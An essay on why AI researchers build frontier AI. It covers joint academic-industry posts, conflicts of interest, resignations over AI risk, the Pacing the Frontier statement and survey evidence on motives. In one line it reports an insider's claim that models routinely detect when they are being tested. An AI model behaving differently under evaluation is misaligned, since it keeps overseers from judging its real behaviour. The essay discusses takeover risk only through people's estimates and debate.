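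Akcigit and colleagues use LeCun as an example of researchers moving from universities to companies, which is only partly right, since he never left his university. Their statistics have the same problem because people are classified by whichever job pays more. A professor who earns most of her income at a company counts as an industry researcher even if she still teaches.

The two employers first have to agree on how to divide the researcher's time. Suppose a professor earns $150,000 a year and a company would pay her $600,000 for full-time work. If she spends one day a week at the company and each employer pays for its share of her time, she gets $120,000 from each. Her income rises by 60%, and half of it comes from her one day at the company. Many American universities already let professors consult for about a day a week, so this arrangement needn't look unusual.

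Ideas are much harder to divide. Something she thinks of on the company's day may solve a problem she was working on at the university the day before. Universities usually claim inventions that their staff make with university resources, and companies usually claim whatever their employees invent at work. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 2011, a Stanford researcher had promised to assign his inventions to the university in the future. He then went to a biotechnology company to learn a technique, and signed a form there that assigned his inventions to the company immediately. The company's form took precedence, and the Supreme Court held that federal funding for the research did not automatically make Stanford the owner.

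A contract for a joint appointment can settle such questions in advance. For example, it could say that each employer owns whatever the researcher makes with its equipment. In AI, that would favour the company, which would own any project that needed thousands of chips. The professor would get computing power but might need permission to publish what she did with it, losing one of the main advantages of being a professor.

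Her students could get internships, better data and a supervisor who knows which problems matter in practice. But they would see less of her, and a thesis that relies on a company's chips could fail if the company lost interest in the project. If she would otherwise leave the university altogether, the joint post may still be better for them. Miserocchi and colleagues cite earlier research which found that students launched fewer start-ups after technology companies hired away AI professors.

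Students also leave universities for companies. Parekh quotes a press report that puts a Harvard computer science PhD student's stipend at $4,205 a month, or about $50,000 a year. In the same report, MIT professor Jim Collins worries that companies that hire students before they finish are "eating seed corn for the field", because those students will never become the professors who train the next generation. A joint appointment could let some of them work at a company and also train students.

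Even a well-written contract can't remove the conflict of interest. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* uses a standard definition, under which a person has a conflict if she must exercise judgement on someone else's behalf and has an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable. By that definition, every academic with a company post has one, even if she never acts on it. She may have to review a paper that criticises her company's model, advise a student on whether to study the model's failures, or tell a government committee how dangerous it is. She might do all of this honestly, but other people can't easily check whether she has.

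Disclosure helps only if researchers report their industry ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) examined a neighbouring field, in which scholars often study the companies that support them. The 10% of authors with the most industry ties, measured in years of funding or collaboration, accounted for 79% of all ties. Authors with ten years of ties disclosed them in only about 58% of their papers. AI researchers may be more open, because many list their employer under their name, but they could leave out consulting contracts or shareholdings just as easily.

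A joint appointment can also protect a researcher's independence, because a professor who can go back to teaching has less to fear from disagreeing with a company than an employee with no other job. LeCun argued in public for years that large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, while Meta was spending heavily on them. He might have been safe even without a university post, since he had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

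Formal joint posts seem to be uncommon. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* cites a survey of authors in many disciplines. Among those who listed more than one affiliation, at most 4.6% in any discipline combined a university with a company. Akcigit and colleagues measured more broadly how many academics had a second job outside higher education.

| Second jobs outside higher education | 2001–2016 | 2017–2021 |
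|---|---|---|
| Academic AI researchers who had one | 9.9% | 11.5% |
| Share of academic AI researchers' earnings | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| Academic researchers in all fields who had one | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| Share of their earnings | 5.1% | 5.0% |

The share of AI researchers with second jobs rose slightly while the share among researchers in general hardly changed, which suggests that demand for AI skills caused the increase. In the later period, 12.8% of everyone whose main job was in higher education, including people who did no research, had a second job. The records don't show whether an AI researcher's second job was at a frontier laboratory or had anything to do with AI. They also leave out most consulting, which is probably the most common way for a professor to work for a company.

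### What universities still offer

A university can't match a company's pay or chips, but it can let people choose their own questions and publish the answers without asking permission. The security expert Schneier argues in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* that science depends on universities for independent criticism and for research driven by curiosity instead of profit. An academic who finds a dangerous fault in a company's model can make it public without first persuading managers, as an employee may have to.

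The most promising researchers are also the most likely to give up this freedom. Schneier cites a 2025 model built on data from nearly seven million papers. In it, scholars who were about five years into their careers and among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. That figure combines the effects of career stage and citations, and very few of the veterans move.

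AI researchers who leave universities for industry may do less original work afterwards. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAlex, an open index of research papers, to follow scholars who made this move over the past decade. Their later papers tended to be less novel and to have less impact. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers who moved gained citations at first, but the gain faded.

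Working for a company might cause this decline by directing people towards safer, more commercial problems. But there are two other plausible explanations. One is that companies hire people who have just done exceptional work, and most people follow their best work with something more ordinary wherever they work. The other is that companies keep their most original results secret, so only the duller ones are published. In that case, the researchers would be as inventive as ever, but the public would still be worse off.

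Other comparisons favour industry. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) summarises earlier findings that papers by industry teams are more likely to be highly cited and to be "disruptive", which roughly means that later authors cite them instead of the earlier work they built on. Miserocchi and colleagues describe the same research as finding that academics produce more novel work. Both can be true, because a paper that combines ideas in a new way may be ignored, while a less unusual one changes later research. These findings also don't contradict the 2025 study, which compared the same people before and after a move, rather than different teams.

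Industry may also affect what people study, regardless of how good the results are. *Towards Industrial Convergence* describes a narrowing of topics that is most marked in papers with industry authors. A researcher who joins a company to run larger experiments may therefore have fewer kinds of experiment to choose from.

Even in 2021, fewer than 4% of AI researchers in American universities left for industry, although the best-paid people in industry then earned five times as much as the best-paid academics. This doesn't prove that those who stayed preferred freedom to money, because many of them had probably never had a good offer. But about 30% of those who left were no longer in industry five years later, when they knew what both kinds of job were like.

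Having a paper accepted at ICLR affected the careers of male and female students and postdocs differently. Men became more likely to join one of the six large companies but no more likely to get a tenure-track job. Women became about 7 percentage points more likely to be in a tenure-track job a year or two later, with no lasting change in their chance of joining one of the companies. Women may have had different preferences, or universities may have tried harder to recruit them. The estimates are imprecise because the sample included only 728 women.

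The institutional view is weakest at explaining why people worked on neural networks before there was much reward for it. Salaries and chips can't explain why Hinton and LeCun started, but they better explain why so many people entered the field after 2012 and why so many of those people now work for a few large companies.

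## The case for refusing the work or slowing it

A salary can explain why someone builds frontier AI, but that doesn't justify putting other people in danger. Opponents of the work think the other reasons don't justify it either, at least for now. A curious researcher can study existing models. A delay would postpone cures, and some sick people would die in the meantime, but extinction would be permanent. And someone who fears that a rival will build advanced AI has reason to seek an agreement with the rival before racing.

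The argument rests on three claims: the risk is far above what people accept from other technologies, extra time would reduce it, and most of the people exposed to it never agreed to it. These can be true even if a catastrophe is unlikely. Many builders accept all three, so their critics can argue from the builders' own estimates.

Some people who find this argument convincing refuse the work or leave. Others stay to work on safety, or stay while asking for a slowdown that would bind every company. Jacob Coxon did all of these within six weeks in 2026.

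### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a language model acquires its basic abilities. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* describes him as a core contributor to OpenAI's GPT-4o. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. A week before he resigned, he switched from training models to researching how to make them safer, but this didn't relieve what he called a "feeling of impending doom". He announced on 8 September that he had left.

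In his announcement, Coxon tried to explain why people who fear AI keep building it. He wrote that many staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to Fortune (2026). He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that he called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should take from inside a private company's chat system. He argued that anyone who tries to rush alignment should first be extremely confident that no safer path exists.

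This is a good reply to the careful-builder argument, because Coxon can accept that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and still object that Anthropic hasn't shown that the race is unavoidable.

He didn't accuse Anthropic of misconduct. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future because, he said, a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also said that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them. His resignation is evidence of what one insider expects, but it gives outsiders no specific wrongdoing to investigate.

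Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. But Hubinger stayed at the company and described it as "trying its best" in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The two seem to agree about the danger, so they may disagree about how much good a person can do inside the company.

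Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days, while a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's audience was bigger because the public was already angry about data centres. He also cites research by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on how hearing a claim repeatedly can make it seem plausible. This can happen with true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of the audience isn't evidence that Coxon was right.

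### Why builders continue, according to MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US non-profit that has warned about superhuman AI for over two decades. Aaron Scher, who works there, told the broadcaster TVW that the field is trying to build AI "far smarter than all humans" without knowing how to do it safely. If he is right, the builders are also endangering themselves, which money alone does not explain well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI's public advocacy, suggest several other explanations in *Making Sense of the Death Race*.

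Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers have become used to extreme risks. Bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Dario Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%, which is at least 10,000 times as high. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI researchers to anaesthetists, who for more than two decades accepted a death rate over a hundred times today's. The anaesthetists accepted it because their record looked good by the standards of health care, not because they were callous. Simple monitoring rules later brought the deaths down.

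A defender of Amodei could object that engineers calculate the risk of a bridge failing, while his figure is a guess. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a guess can be too low as well as too high. A better objection is that the comparison leaves out the benefits of AI. A patient might reasonably accept a 10% chance of dying in an operation that would save her life if it succeeded. But she would be accepting that risk only for herself, and a surgeon couldn't accept it on behalf of everyone in the city.

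Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many builders don't feel what they say they believe. They quote a founder who said, before starting his company, that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They argue that someone who had really imagined the deaths of his friends and their children wouldn't have said this so lightly. They add that people who seriously expected superintelligence to kill everyone didn't start AI companies in 2015, which left the field to those who had persuaded themselves that things would be fine.

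The two writers admit that much of this is guesswork, and Coxon's account contradicts part of it. He agrees with them about OpenAI's staff, but he also says that many executives and senior researchers speak moderately to the press and express their fear in private. If so, those people feel more fear than they show in public, not less.

Events have also weakened one of MIRI's inferences. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that people who dreaded both their own AI and China's would at least have raised the idea of an international treaty. They took the silence as a sign that China was an excuse. In July 2026, Amodei and more than a thousand other people at AI companies asked for international tools to slow AI down. Perhaps China was never just an excuse for them, or a year of rapid progress changed their minds.

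### Staying to work on safety

Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published twelve of its filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on its site frominside.ai. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, thinks probably nobody would control a superintelligence. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. In the same series, Neel Nanda says he stays at Google DeepMind because his work reduces the risk.

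One complaint in these testimonies is that companies celebrate the people who build models more than those who urge caution. This is plausible, because colleagues notice a new flagship model more easily than an accident that didn't happen. But safety staff might feel overlooked even if they weren't, and nobody has measured whether they are.

The case for staying is that companies will keep building for now, and a safety researcher can do more with access to the best models. Its main weakness is that a safety team could do excellent work and still fall behind the models it is meant to make safe. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks, and that they will eventually meet problems they need longer to solve. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google commented that researchers can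 test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

The interviews show that some well-placed people hold these views, but not how common the views are. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it admits that safety staff are over-represented and that those who agreed to talk mostly had something to say. It has published only 12 of its 22 recorded interviews. Palisade is also not neutral, since Palisade Research's *About Palisade* lists slowing potentially dangerous research among its aims. Lab employees can be biased in the other direction, and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

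### Asking for a pace that binds everyone

*Pacing the Frontier*, a signed statement, asks the US government to back international work on technical and political tools for controlling how fast AI improves once AI systems do much of the research. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. It argues that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the means to slow the whole frontier together. It doesn't specify the tools, but one obvious candidate is a way for rivals to check how much computing power each is using to train new models.

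The statement had 1,134 signatures on 28 July 2026, the day it came out, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signers included Amodei and four of Anthropic's other founders, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The programmer Willison later gave the total as 1,324.

Anthropic's staff were much more likely to sign the letter than those of the other companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints estimates from that evening that nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with about 3% at OpenAI and about 2% at Google DeepMind. The estimates used staff numbers from LinkedIn.

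The shares are rough, because LinkedIn profiles are an unreliable way to count staff and some signers listed under Google may work outside DeepMind. People who didn't sign didn't necessarily disagree, since some may never have seen the statement and others may have thought it too weak.

Soares was among those who thought it too weak, and he accused its writers of "softpedaling". He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20% or above 90%, and that a bridge that experts disagreed about in this way would be closed at once. The blogger thezvi also found the wording soft but defended it, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether it was time to slow down.

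The signers disagreed widely in their comments, so readers can't infer much about someone's beliefs from a signature alone. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell wrote that building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them was "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

Other proposals go much further. In 2025, more than 50,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to AI Safety Newsletter. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks the world should probably slow down now. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about a half if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. *Labs are begging for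 someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doubts that any lab can responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

### What people gave up

Most people risked very little by signing the statement. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and an Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with the chief executive. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Still, nearly a quarter of the first signers withheld their names, so some may have expected trouble from colleagues or future employers.

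Speaking out seems to have become easier. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Six of them stayed anonymous, The Hill reports. The later letter has more than a thousand names, though it asked for different things. The growth might mean that more people are worried, or only that worried people now risk less by saying so.

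Coxon gave up more, because he left Anthropic after four months and its staff have to stay for six before any of their shares vest. He pointed out to Axios that he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing for the company. But he still holds shares in OpenAI, and three years in the industry may have left him able to afford the loss. His resignation shows that he wanted to leave more than he wanted the Anthropic shares, though a colleague with children and a mortgage might weigh the same fear differently.

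Resignations can also have several causes. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he warned that the "world is in peril". Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that he meant a series of connected crises, not just AI, and that he felt he had achieved what he hoped to at the company. Counting him as someone who quit only over AI would be misleading.

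Everyone in these cases chose to speak publicly, and people with strong fears have more reason to do so than people who think the risk is small and enjoy their jobs. We therefore can't infer from these cases how many builders are afraid. They do show that fear of AI can lead an experienced builder to leave, and that many others can share some of that fear and stay.

### Whether leaving or slowing would help

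If worried people leave, their employers may become less careful. Suppose 30% of a company's staff and 30% of its new recruits are cautious. Each year, a fifth of the cautious staff and a twentieth of the others leave. The cautious share falls to about 18% after five years and eventually settles near 10%.

This is a serious loss only if cautious staff affect what the company does. If they would have spent those years making its models more capable, their departure might slow the company slightly without making it more reckless. They may also stay in the industry. Leike, for example, left OpenAI and signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an employee of Anthropic, a competitor.

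Another reply is that the danger is overstated. Yann LeCun told TVW's audience that he considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will control what information people see. He thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, notes that some sceptics go further and treat the companies' warnings as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. The AI researcher David Krueger rejected that explanation in testimony to the Canadian parliament, published by openparliament.ca. He accepted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate, but pointed out that the concerns are decades old and predate OpenAI and Anthropic.

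The case for delay fails only if the danger is very small or waiting would do almost nothing to reduce it. In the worked example, a year's wait was worthwhile if it cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.125 percentage points. Someone who put the whole risk at only 1% should therefore still wait if the year would remove an eighth of it. LeCun could answer that the risk is lower still, or that researchers can't make a kind of system safe before anyone knows how to build it.

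His worry about centralised control doesn't depend on the size of the takeover risk, and a slowdown could centralise control further by leaving AI in the hands of a few companies or officials. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a US AI company, shares this worry and signed the statement partly because of it. He thinks a system for slowing AI is more likely to let one group "own the future" if people have to invent it during a crisis.

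The reply with the most political support is that if one country slows, another will take the lead. President Trump has emphasised winning the race with China. The argument assumes that the other country wouldn't slow down too, that it could keep advancing without the leader's work to copy, and that falling behind would be worse than the danger of going fast. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about China inside the labs, which helped justify pressing ahead.

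This reply is a much stronger argument against one country stopping alone than against the statement, whose signers want an international effort. Dylan Moore of OpenAI signed it but insisted that the United States should keep its edge and avoid slowing down while its competitors advance. Krueger thinks builders are wrong to consider an international agreement impossible, and suggests enforcing one through the supply of computer chips. SMARTmania reports that Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, since any of them could stop on its own.

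In addition, each leading company's nearest rivals are American rather than Chinese. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share the lead, while the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are a few months behind. A leading company that paused alone for a month would therefore mostly lose ground to its American competitors. The US government could prevent that by slowing all three at once, and it wouldn't need China's agreement for a pause that short.

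## Do the reasons researchers give match the choices they make?

Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, which lends some support to what he said about his fears. Most researchers never make such a visible sacrifice, and most evidence about their motives comes from what they say in surveys and interviews. Economists call these reports **stated preference**, as opposed to **revealed preference**, which is what people's choices show when they have to give up one good thing to get another.

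Researchers' stated reasons partly match their choices. AI researchers tend to rate interesting work above pay, and some scientists accept lower pay for more scientific freedom. But the best evidence of this trade-off comes from biologists and concerns the freedom to publish. It can't show whether people build AI because they hope to cure diseases or because they think somebody else would build it anyway.

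### What researchers say they want from a job

For *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (2020), Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot of CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, surveyed people who had recently finished AI PhDs at 20 leading US universities. They emailed 2,325 graduates between November 2019 and January 2020, and 254 completed the survey.

In one question, respondents rated what makes a job attractive. Between 64% and 70% gave the top rating, "extremely important", to each of four factors: opportunities for growth, colleagues and professional culture, freedom to pursue their own research interests, and interesting technical challenges. About half gave it to salary, location and social impact, and fewer gave it to computing power and data.

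The low rating for computing power is surprising, since computing power seems to be one of the main things companies can offer and universities can't. Perhaps it mattered less in 2019, when a small group could still do a lot of leading AI research on a few chips. Respondents may also have seen chips as a means to an interesting technical challenge and given the top rating only to the challenge.

Respondents also selected up to five considerations that had mattered most when they chose their first job after the PhD. The same four came up often, but 63% also selected location, and social impact seemed to matter less than it had when they described an attractive job. This might mean that people like the idea of doing good more than they act on it. It might also reflect the question formats, since respondents could rate everything as extremely important when describing an attractive job but could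 select only five considerations here.

General ratings and particular decisions also differ on salary. Aiken and colleagues found no clear difference between US citizens and international graduates in how important they considered salary in general. But 61% of the international graduates who worked in the United States said it was a main consideration in choosing their first job, compared with 41% of US citizens. The two groups may have valued money equally but faced different circumstances. For example, 44% of those international graduates also had to think about immigration, which no US citizen mentioned.

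A Russian survey found much the same order of priorities. ITMO, a university in St Petersburg, and the technology company VK surveyed 300 machine-learning specialists, from junior staff to heads of department. ITMO.NEWS reports that when choosing a workplace, 70% called the nature of the tasks crucial, 48% a high salary, and 23% the company's leadership in its field. It also reports that 70% saw creating a technology that shapes the industry as the peak of a career, compared with 37% for becoming a top manager.

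At least 18% of respondents must have called both tasks and salary crucial, because the two figures add up to 118%. Neither figure shows how much money anyone would give up for better tasks. Someone who expects every employer to pay well can truthfully say that she chooses jobs for their tasks, but still leave if her pay is halved. VK also employs machine-learning specialists, so it has an interest in how the profession appears. Some respondents may have told it what they thought a possible employer wanted to hear.

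### What they say in interviews

Interviews can get closer to how a person reasons. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences and found the other five through recommendations. Sixty-six of the researchers worked in academia, 21 in industry, seven in both and three at research institutes.

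Gates asked about motivation only in the early interviews, so just 22 people have a recorded answer. That is too few to show how common any motive is, especially among the seven who worked in both academia and industry.

In Gates's *Interview with David Duvenaud*, Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, says "I don't think our motivations are very clear to us" and guesses that his own main motive is status. He also enjoyed having people ask for his opinion and not having a large hierarchy above him. He hated having to guess whether a field he didn't understand was any good. Another large motive was the company of people in AI safety, whose honesty with themselves he admired.

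A book on probability theory convinced Duvenaud that there was one simple way to handle all reasoning under uncertainty. He found deep learning intellectually unsatisfying, but reluctantly moved into it because it worked so well. He then settled on a specialty that was fun and didn't need an engineering effort on the scale of OpenAI's. He said he would have worked on something else if he had been trying his hardest to build AGI.

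When Gates asked about the benefits of AI, Duvenaud mentioned curing disease. He hadn't mentioned it when explaining why he did his job, and he hadn't said that somebody else would do the work anyway. A researcher can sincerely believe in a benefit that has little to do with why she does her job, so surveys of what researchers expect from AI are poor evidence of their motives.

Another interviewee, a computational neuroscientist, valued AI as a way to understand the brain. In *Interview with cvgig*, the neuroscientist complained that companies pay for small gains over their competitors, and that this holds back work on understanding how the systems operate. The neuroscientist also doubted that just making systems bigger would lead to general intelligence, but admitted to not wanting to do that work, "which is maybe biasing my response".

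That remark reverses the usual order, in which people first decide what is true and then choose their work. If disliking large-scale engineering makes someone doubt it will succeed, enjoying it could make someone else too confident that it will succeed or is safe.

Gates's project also gives some idea of how often an argument changes what people do. The interviews were mostly about the risks of advanced AI. Five or six months later, 51% of the participants who answered a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said it had led them to do anything new at work. Gates also asked some participants whether they would work on AI alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of these said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Some of the others accepted that there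 was a problem but felt it wasn't theirs to solve.

These people may well have meant what they said about risk. A PhD student can't easily change her topic in five months, and 15% is a fairly large effect for one conversation. But anyone relying on a survey of their beliefs alone would have greatly overestimated how much their work had changed.

### Belief that AI is inevitable

The argument that someone will build AI anyway can motivate researchers only if they believe it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked about a related belief. In June and July 2024, the team at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 responses. It thinks this is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. In the survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed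 and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed.

They didn't ask about motives, and a researcher can agree that AGI is inevitable while still thinking that her own work makes a difference. They also left AGI undefined and gave no date, so someone who expects it in 300 years could agree without feeling that another researcher is about to take her place.

Still, the answers help check how people might use the belief that AGI is inevitable. O'Donovan and colleagues found that people who held this belief were much more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Believers also tended to see more benefits than risks, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, which reports that 29% of the whole sample wanted the fastest possible development and about 40% did not. In his 2015 email to Elon Musk, Sam Altman treated inevitability as a reason for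 a worried person to build AI. If most believers reasoned as he did, few of them would want AI to arrive as fast as possible.

Perhaps both views come from being impressed by the technology. Someone who thinks AI works very well may expect it to reach AGI and look forward to the results. Or people who already want AI soon may find it comforting to think nobody could stop it. The UCL survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Some of those who thought AGI inevitable were also worried about it, with 5% naming existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't think it inevitable.

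Two thirds of respondents also agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. Since 51% thought AGI inevitable, at least a sixth of respondents must have held both views. These respondents don't seem to treat inevitability as a complete excuse.

### What scientists give up in order to publish

Choices between job offers can show how much people will give up in salary for something they say they value. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, looked at companies that let researchers pursue their own questions and publish the answers. If scientists value this freedom, these companies should be able to hire them for less.

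But simply comparing salaries across companies could hide the discount. Taking part in open science may give a company earlier access to useful discoveries, and the company may share the resulting profits with its staff. Companies that allow publishing may also hire better scientists, who could earn high pay anywhere. Both would make publishing appear to raise salaries, even if every scientist would accept a pay cut to publish.

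Stern solved this by using the job offers that many postdoctoral biologists receive before accepting one. Suppose that two biologists, Ana and Ben, each get two offers, and that Ana is the stronger scientist. The salaries in this example are invented.

| | Job that allows publishing | Job that forbids it | Price of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $135,000 | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| Ben | $90,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |

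Ana and Ben are each offered 10% less for a job that allows publishing than for one that forbids it. Ana takes the job that allows publishing, at $135,000, and Ben takes the one that forbids it, at $100,000. An economist who saw only the salaries they accepted would conclude that publishing jobs pay 35% more.

In simplified form, the salary w that a company offers a scientist is

log w = a + bP

where a is what the scientist's ability is worth to employers, P is 1 if the job allows publishing and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the effect of publishing on pay. Subtracting one of Ana's offers from the other removes a, because Ana is equally able in both. What remains is b, which here is log(0.9), or about −0.105. The economist doesn't need to measure her ability, which is fortunate, since employers learn things about candidates that no dataset contains.

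Stern found that offers from science-oriented employers came with lower pay, even after he excluded academic jobs. The result depended critically on comparing offers made to the same person. Because these were real offers, this is strong evidence that researchers must give up some pay for scientific freedom.

The design removes differences between people but not every difference between jobs. If companies that allow publishing also tend to have friendlier colleagues or more interesting problems, part of Ana's $15,000 pays for those. But the discount could also understate how much scientists like publishing. If publishing makes Ana more productive and that raises her pay by 4%, but she still earns 10% less overall, her employer must have taken off about 14% for the freedom to publish.

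Paying for the right to publish also doesn't prove a love of knowledge. Suppose Ana gives up $45,000 over three years. If her papers raise her chance of later getting a job worth an extra $400,000 by 15 percentage points, they are worth $60,000 to her on average. She would gain $15,000 on average, so she could make this choice even if she cared only about money. This is a realistic worry in AI, where a paper accepted at a leading conference makes its author more likely to get a job at a large technology company.

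In *The Price of Silence*, Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach, who study scientists' careers, tested whether scientists differ in the price they put on publishing. They surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists, described industrial research jobs that differed only in whether they allowed publishing, and asked for the lowest salary each person would accept. This keeps other differences between jobs, such as friendlier colleagues, from affecting the answers, but the job offers were hypothetical.

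Respondents varied widely in how much money they would want in return for giving up publishing. Many cared little about publishing, and some seemed to consider it a burden. More able scientists generally valued publishing more, so they wanted more money to give it up. People's reasons for publishing, such as advancing science or improving their career prospects, also helped predict how much they wanted, even among people who considered publishing equally important.

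In a later test, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) studied more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs. They concluded that willingness to pay for publishing is far from universal, though some candidates were unwilling to give up publishing.

This variation affects how to read Stern's result. Suppose that, to stop publishing, one of four equally able scientists would accept $5,000 less a year, while the others would need an extra $5,000, $20,000 and $60,000. A secretive company that needs only two of them can hire the first two for an extra $5,000 each, although the average extra pay needed across all four is $20,000. The pay gap between job offers depends on which scientists companies need to persuade, so a small gap is compatible with some scientists caring a great deal about publishing.

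Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred academia, and cared more about salary and access to resources. So if AI companies' staff seem less interested in open science than professors are, that difference may have existed before they were hired.

These results are hard to apply to frontier AI, because the job that best satisfies a researcher's curiosity may not let her publish. For a biologist, the job that allows publishing usually also offers more scientific freedom. An AI researcher may have to choose between a university where she can publish and a company where she can study a far more capable model in secret. If she chooses the company, she may have given up publishing out of curiosity.

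### Why stated reasons can mislead

People may give answers that make them look good. "I wanted to work on hard problems" sounds better than "I wanted the money", and the same person might answer a colleague, a recruiter and an anonymous form differently. But some people will admit to an unflattering motive, as Duvenaud did. He told Gates that people have to accept motives that sound bad, and that he had seen others wreck their lives by deciding to want whatever was socially acceptable.

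Survey researchers can estimate this bias with a list experiment. They show half the respondents four harmless reasons for taking a job, and the other half the same four plus "it paid the most". Respondents say only how many of the reasons apply to them, not which ones. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second averages 2.6, pay was a reason for about half of the second group. If only 40% admit this when asked directly, about 10% are hiding it.

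People who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. In Aiken and colleagues' sample, 54% worked in academia and 38% in the private sector, whereas an earlier CSET study of graduates' CVs found 34% in academia and 60% in the private sector. If salary were a main consideration for, say, 35% of academics and 60% of people in companies, the overall figure would be 45% with the survey's mix of the two groups and 51% with the CV study's mix.

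Correcting a sample for personality is harder than correcting it for employer. Gates recalls in *Re: “Targeted Outreach to Experienced Researchers”* that few people agreed to be interviewed, and that those who did tended to be sociable, have time to spare and want to talk about their work, help out or earn the fee. People who love their work are probably more likely to spend an hour describing it. The UCL team likewise expects that people interested in its questions were more likely to answer them. A larger sample doesn't remove this bias, because asking more people in the same way attracts more of the same kind of volunteer.

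Respondents may also adopt their reasons after making the choice. Most of Aiken and colleagues' respondents had finished their PhDs between 2014 and 2018, so some were recalling a decision from five years earlier. Someone who took a job for the money might have since come to love its technical problems and remember them as the reason she applied. Respondents were most likely to consider future jobs in the sector where they already worked, and they rated that sector slightly more favourably. That preference may have led them to choose the sector or resulted from the choice.

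Duvenaud suspected that academics do something like this. He thought that researchers have to find a niche, that most niches aren't very important, and that people then invent a principle to explain why theirs will win in the long run. He added that he might still be doing it himself.

Sauermann and Roach partly avoid the problem by surveying people before they enter the job market. But a student who has already decided to join a company may have started telling herself that publishing doesn't matter.

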